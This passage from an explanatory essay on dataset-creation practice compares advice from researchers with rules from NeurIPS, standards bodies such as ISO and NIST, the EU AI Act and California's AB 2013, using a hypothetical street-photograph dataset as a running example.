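3. Start early and expect to redo the work.
4. Document the dataset openly, including its limitations, and keep doing so after release.
5. Design it for particular users, and think about how others could misuse it.
6. Consider privacy and consent beyond what the law demands.
7. Make the dataset you need instead of settling for data you happen to find.

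Some of this advice is about attitude. Camacho-Collados warned that the first version of a dataset has "almost zero chance" of being the final one, which helps a team plan its time but gives an outsider nothing to check. Other advice is more practical. The WorldStrat team wanted charities with little money to be able to use its satellite images, so it took most of the data from free sources and made sure modest computers could handle it.

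The seventh recommendation goes against common practice. Wang, who worked on GLUE, said most people look for existing material they can adapt instead of trying to produce what they need. Making data to order gives a team control over consent, labels and coverage, but few teams can afford it.

Orr and Crawford also want dataset creation to become a profession, with its own norms, tools and habits. There are precedents in neighbouring work, such as a 2026 European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, listed by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. But many people make a single dataset to build a model and will never join a profession, so they would still need advice written for beginners.

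Zhao and colleagues direct most of their proposals at institutions, because they doubt that individual creators can fix the problems alone. They want funders to pay for maintenance as well as new models, and research communities to expect data workers to be paid at least the local minimum wage. They also want tools for tracing who uses a dataset, and accessible legal guides so that creators don't have to become legal experts.

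Two of their interviewees show what a legal guide could and couldn't do. One had to consult an intellectual property lawyer to learn what the team could store, and a guide might have answered much of that question. Another spent two years downloading files by hand because the sites didn't allow scraping. A guide could have confirmed that this was necessary, but it wouldn't have made the work faster.

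The most detailed advice came from the 30 people whom Mozilla and EleutherAI brought together in June 2024, and Baack and colleagues published it in 2025. They advise teams to keep each item's web address, crawl date and permissions, and to say what "high-quality" means for their dataset. They warn against using machine translation to fill gaps in small languages, because the translations are often poor and miss cultural details. They also advise against writing terms of use that nobody can enforce.

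Their principles include reciprocity, which means giving something back to the people who supplied the data. The Common Pile team, for example, sent its transcripts to the YouTube channels whose videos it had used. This takes little effort when a team knows its sources, but a team with 12.8 billion scraped images would struggle to identify the people who supplied them.

### Choices the proposals leave open

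All three groups want teams to explain how they made a dataset, include more kinds of people and places, and maintain the data after release. Their advice is less helpful when two good aims conflict.

When researchers delete someone's photograph from a benchmark at that person's request, later models are tested on a slightly different set of images from earlier ones. One deletion hardly matters, but a thousand could make the scores hard to compare. Baack and colleagues recognise this conflict between removal and reproducibility. They ask teams to plan for removals and document them, but they don't say how many images can be deleted before a benchmark needs a new version.

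Opting out can also hurt people it wasn't aimed at. An owner who wants to keep AI companies away may block every crawler, including Common Crawl's, which shuts out academic researchers. Small teams usually can't buy a licence from the owner as a large company can. Baack and colleagues hope that more precise signals will help by letting owners refuse some uses and allow others.

Creators also disagree about how large a dataset should be. One of Zhao's interviewees would rather make small datasets for specific uses, because a single dataset for all of South Asia "definitely won't work properly". Another doubted that anyone would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. General advice to be careful doesn't help a team choose between these approaches.

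Deciding when to withhold a dataset is harder still. Orr and Crawford say that creators need the courage to stop a release when necessary, but they don't say how likely or serious the misuse must be to justify withholding the data.

### Who sets rules and who checks them

Only an organisation with some power over dataset creators can turn advice into a requirement. The main candidates include ISO and IEC, which publish international standards, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency.

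| Source of the rule | What it covers | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Hosting and metadata for datasets that authors submit | A validation program and reviewers | Possible rejection or removal from the proceedings |
| Hugging Face | Optional dataset cards | Nobody has to | The dataset can stay online |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3 | How an organisation manages data quality | The organisation or an outside assessor | No valid claim to meet the standard |
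| NIST's draft | Public documentation of datasets and models | Nobody, unless an adopter arranges it | No valid claim to conform |
| EU AI Act | A public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office | Corrective measures or a fine |
| California's AB 2013 | A public summary of the data behind a generative AI system | The act names no inspector | The act sets no penalty of its own |

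#### Conferences

NeurIPS reviews dataset papers in a track now called Evaluations and Datasets. The track's 2026 rules require eight kinds of responsible-AI information: limitations, biases, sensitive information, suitable uses, social impact, whether any data are synthetic, source datasets, and how the team collected and processed the data. Papers that leave these out may be rejected. An invalid metadata file or inaccessible data can lead to rejection before review, and authors who don't publish an accepted dataset on time may lose their place in the proceedings.

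The responsible-AI fields were optional in 2025, before the requirement, and NeurIPS reports that few authors filled them in. Licence information was compulsory, yet 11.9 per cent of initial submissions lacked it. To make the new fields easier to complete, Vanschoren and colleagues offer authors an online editor and a program that checks the file.

Checks on the data itself are less thorough. In a survey after the 2025 round, 155 of the 2,680 reviewers responded, and 11 per cent of them said they had relied on the papers without inspecting the datasets. The true share could be higher, because reviewers who answer a survey may also be more likely to inspect the data.

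Of the 851 authors who responded to the survey, 58 per cent thought the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, and 15 per cent saw little effect. The survey didn't measure whether the datasets had improved.

#### Hosting platforms

A conference reaches only the people who want to publish there. The NeurIPS track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, while Hugging Face has more than 500,000 public datasets, according to Arda and colleagues. A platform could reach far more dataset creators than any conference by adding a few required questions to its upload form.

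So far, Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse can generate basic metadata from an uploaded dataset, but authors must add the responsible-AI information themselves. The organisers of the 2025 track asked for better platform support because it would reduce the work for authors.

Optional documentation is often missing. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted about 2.3 million models on Hugging Face in December 2025, of which 753,881 had no documentation file. The count doesn't include datasets, but Hugging Face makes documentation optional for those too. A compulsory form would give every upload a documentation file, but hurried uploaders might enter "none" in every field or move to another site.

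#### Standards bodies

Standards bodies can address datasets in two main ways, by regulating how an organisation works or by specifying what it writes down. ISO (2024) took the first approach in ISO/IEC 5259-3, which covers how to plan, maintain and improve data quality. An organisation can assess itself or pay someone else to do it, and SGS's *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification* advertises an assessment service. The standard costs 159 Swiss francs, which is little for a company but enough to put off a student who only wants to know whether it is relevant.

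A certificate would show a buyer that a company has a system for managing quality, but not whether the boxes in a particular set of street photographs are in the right place.

NIST published a first draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) in July. Its dataset template has seven broad fields, of which only the one identifying the dataset is compulsory. The draft recommends two more, on what the data contain and how the organisation managed them. The fields for intended use, usage rights, evaluation and maintenance are optional.

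The draft is voluntary, and any standard based on it would be too. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and planned to revise the text at least once before passing it to a standards committee. That committee could propose it for international adoption, during which members might change it again, so any final standard is some way off.

Europe has a more ambitious draft standard, prEN 18284. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes it as covering the whole process of creating and managing a dataset, with ways to measure whether the data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlines a June 2025 version with sections on release, maintenance and retirement. prEN 18284 isn't among the published standards that Portail Qualité lists for 2026.

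Davenport, who leads the group writing the European standard, asks in his slides how anyone is supposed to standardise phrases in the AI Act such as "strictly necessary". It is harder for a committee to define when a team truly needs a piece of sensitive information than to define a file format.

#### Legislators

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets the format for this summary. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, companies must describe the types and sizes of their data, list sources such as public datasets and scraped websites, and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. They can describe most of this in general terms,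 partly to protect trade secrets.

A company must put the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, as Slaughter and May's *Just in time* explains. The duty began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that lawmakers kept the enforcement date although companies had asked for more time.

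The AI Office can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. But WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that officials won't audit the training content itself. They can act on complaints, or on alerts from a panel of independent experts. Outsiders would therefore have to notice omissions from a summary, usually without access to the data.

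It is too early to judge compliance. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and companies whose models were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to people in the state to post a summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The act sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on other laws.

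### The street photographs under two sets of rules

Suppose the three researchers submit their 5,000 photographs to NeurIPS. They upload the files, download the basic metadata and fill in the eight responsible-AI fields. They must report that few pictures show night scenes, that all the search words were English, and that the pictures show people's faces. They must also say which uses they have tested. If they have never tested the data at dusk, they can't honestly list a crossing signal that works at all hours among those uses.

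The licence field is easier to get wrong. The researchers might enter CC BY, and the validation program would accept it because it is a recognised licence. But the researchers own only the boxes, and the program can't detect that the photographs belong to other people. A reviewer might notice, but only by looking into where the photographs came from.

The EU summary requirement doesn't apply to the researchers, because a pedestrian detector isn't a general-purpose model. It would apply to a company that used their photographs to train a general-purpose model and sold it in Europe. The company would have to describe its sources, but it might not list 5,000 photographs among billions separately. The rule wouldn't require it to report the missing night scenes or the misplaced boxes.

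Neither rule requires anyone to ask the woman in the rain for permission or tell her that her picture is in the dataset. She could read the conference paper and the company's summary and still not know. Privacy law may give her some rights, but she would have to learn that her picture was in the dataset before she could use them.

The existing rules also leave a gap in upkeep. NeurIPS wants the data to stay available after the conference, but none of its eight fields specifically covers who will correct errors or answer complaints in five years. The company's summary is about its model, so it doesn't oblige the researchers to do anything. If the researchers skip the conference and put the pictures on their own website, NeurIPS can't require anything of them.

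### The case for common rules

The argument for common rules has four premises:

1. Dataset creators keep meeting the same problems.
2. A solution that works for one team will often work for others.
3. Few creators have the legal and ethical expertise to find good solutions alone.
4. Creators mostly don't read advice that they are free to ignore.

If all four premises are true, it makes sense for somebody to write common rules and make at least some of them compulsory. Each premise has some evidence for it but also faces a serious objection.

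#### The same problems in different settings

The best-supported premise is that problems recur. Orr and Crawford heard similar complaints from people who film furniture assembly and people who archive the web. Similar problems also occur outside machine learning. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 survey of 7,719 researchers in which 46 per cent had trouble organising data for sharing, 37 per cent had trouble with licences, and 33 per cent didn't know which repository to use.

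The objection to shared guidance is that the same problem may need different answers in different settings. To be diverse, a dataset of chest X-rays needs images from different scanners, while a dataset of street photographs needs images taken in different weather. One of Zhao's interviewees made a similar point about law, that American or European rules may not suit a South Asian country.

A common minimum that each field can add to would answer much of this objection. The NIST draft works this way. Anyone may write a "profile" that adds questions to the shared template or makes optional ones compulsory, but a profile can't remove anything. Amironesei and Dunietz give the example of a privacy policy, which a profile for medical data would probably require and a profile for pictures of the night sky would leave optional.

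Švábenský and colleagues have written something similar for education research. They read 1,125 conference papers, found 172 open datasets, and drew up an eight-point checklist for their field. This was a lot of work for one fairly small field, and somebody would have to repeat it for many others. NIST's shared minimum also requires very little, since a team can meet it by identifying its dataset and leaving the optional questions blank, so most of the protection would have to come from the profiles.

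#### Bad solutions also spread

Some solutions clearly transfer to other datasets. Any team can keep the code that builds its dataset, as WorldStrat's team did, or store the address of the page where each picture appeared. Teams can also host their data somewhere stable. When Švábenský and colleagues checked a 2020 list of 13 public education datasets, four of the links no longer worked.

But a poor solution can spread just as easily. The word list that C4's creators borrowed removed a lot of harmless writing. If a standards body had approved such lists at the time, other teams would have had an official reason to use them, and critics would have had to change the standard as well as people's habits.

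NIST has tried to avoid this by leaving out whole AI systems, because it considers documentation at that level less mature. But waiting for better evidence leaves people without advice in the meantime. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems in response to an earlier outline.

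Bajcsy and Keyrouz propose to keep templates current by regularly comparing them with the documents people upload to Hugging Face. This would speed up revision, but they use "best practices" to mean common practices, which can be far from the best. Popular dataset cards contain very little about risks, so a template that followed them closely might drop the questions that creators most need to answer.

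Standardising the questions teams must answer is safer than standardising the techniques they use. For example, a rule could require teams to report how much text their filter removed from each dialect without saying which filter to use, so the rule would still make sense when better filters came along.

#### Expertise, cost and legal risk

Plenty of evidence shows that dataset creators lack legal help. Baack and colleagues point out that many open projects are run by volunteers with no formal organisation, so there may be no lawyer to ask and nobody clearly responsible for the result. Legal advice wouldn't be enough anyway, because a lawful dataset can still be unfair to people.

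However, following rules also takes expertise, which Sony could pay for but most university groups can't. One of Zhao's interviewees said that the public datasets people use already come mostly from "a very, very small elite cadre" of universities with close ties to industry. Expensive requirements could make that group even smaller. Rich institutions can also spare people to sit on the committees that write the rules. Another interviewee objected to a few companies being free to define what is fair.

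The cost of shared rules depends a lot on what they require. Filling in eight fields with a free editor is cheap, and 82 per cent of the authors who answered the NeurIPS survey said that hosting their data had gone smoothly. Hiring an outside assessor or recruiting people in 81 countries costs much more. Sensible rules would require the cheap steps from every team and the expensive ones only for datasets that could do serious harm. Accessible legal guides would help small teams most, because someone has to pay for the legal research only once.

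Honest disclosure can also expose researchers to lawsuits. If the researchers state that they contacted none of the photographers, a photographer's lawyer could use that statement as evidence. Baack and colleagues report that companies and public-interest groups often give the threat of lawsuits as a reason for saying less about their training data. A disclosure rule could therefore put frank teams at greater legal risk than teams that write vaguely.

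Baack and colleagues suggest a legal "safe harbor" that would let an organisation correct a licensing mistake before facing legal consequences. For example, the researchers could remove a wrongly labelled picture within a set time after the photographer complained. Teams could then admit errors with less risk. But the photographer might get no payment for the earlier copying, and a careless team could call everything a mistake. The protection would probably have to require records showing that the team had checked the licence in good faith. Baack and colleagues do not specify how long the grace period should last, and their proposal covers licences but not the woman's privacy.

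The NIST draft would limit the risk differently, by letting organisations keep full records internally and publish a shorter version without private or proprietary information. This protects people named in the records, but it also lets a company hide embarrassing facts unless a regulator or court can see the full version.

#### Unread advice and filled boxes

Voluntary advice can become well known among researchers and still have a limited effect. The paper that introduced the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable), a voluntary set of principles for research data, has more than 20,000 citations. Yet Švábenský and colleagues found open datasets behind only 204 of the 1,125 education papers they read.

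Lack of help may explain part of this. Švábenský and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 6,091 researchers, in which almost three quarters said they had never received support with publishing data. Hiring one data librarian at a university might achieve more than a new rule would.

Still, making fields compulsory does seem to change what people write down. In the 2025 NeurIPS round, most authors supplied the compulsory fields and few supplied the optional ones. The requirement doesn't explain the whole difference, because the compulsory fields were also easier to fill in, with many generated by the platforms. The 2026 round is a better test, since authors now have to write the difficult answers themselves.

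Critics of checklists would object that a team can fill every box with vague answers. Amironesei and Dunietz argue that people often behave differently when they expect their decisions to become public. This is plausible, but vague answers reveal very little about a team's decisions.

Rules can make box-ticking harder by requiring teams to report the result of a check instead of giving an assurance. A team can answer yes to "Is the dataset accurate?" without opening the files, but if asked how many of 200 random items it found to be wrong, it would have to check them or invent a number.

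A reviewer could test that number by opening 20 random photographs. If the researchers reported almost no errors but one photograph in five had a misplaced box, the reviewer would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one photograph in fifty had a misplaced box, the chance would fall to about one in three. The check would therefore catch gross carelessness but not small exaggerations. It also requires that reviewers be allowed to see the data, which rules it out for some of the most dangerous datasets.
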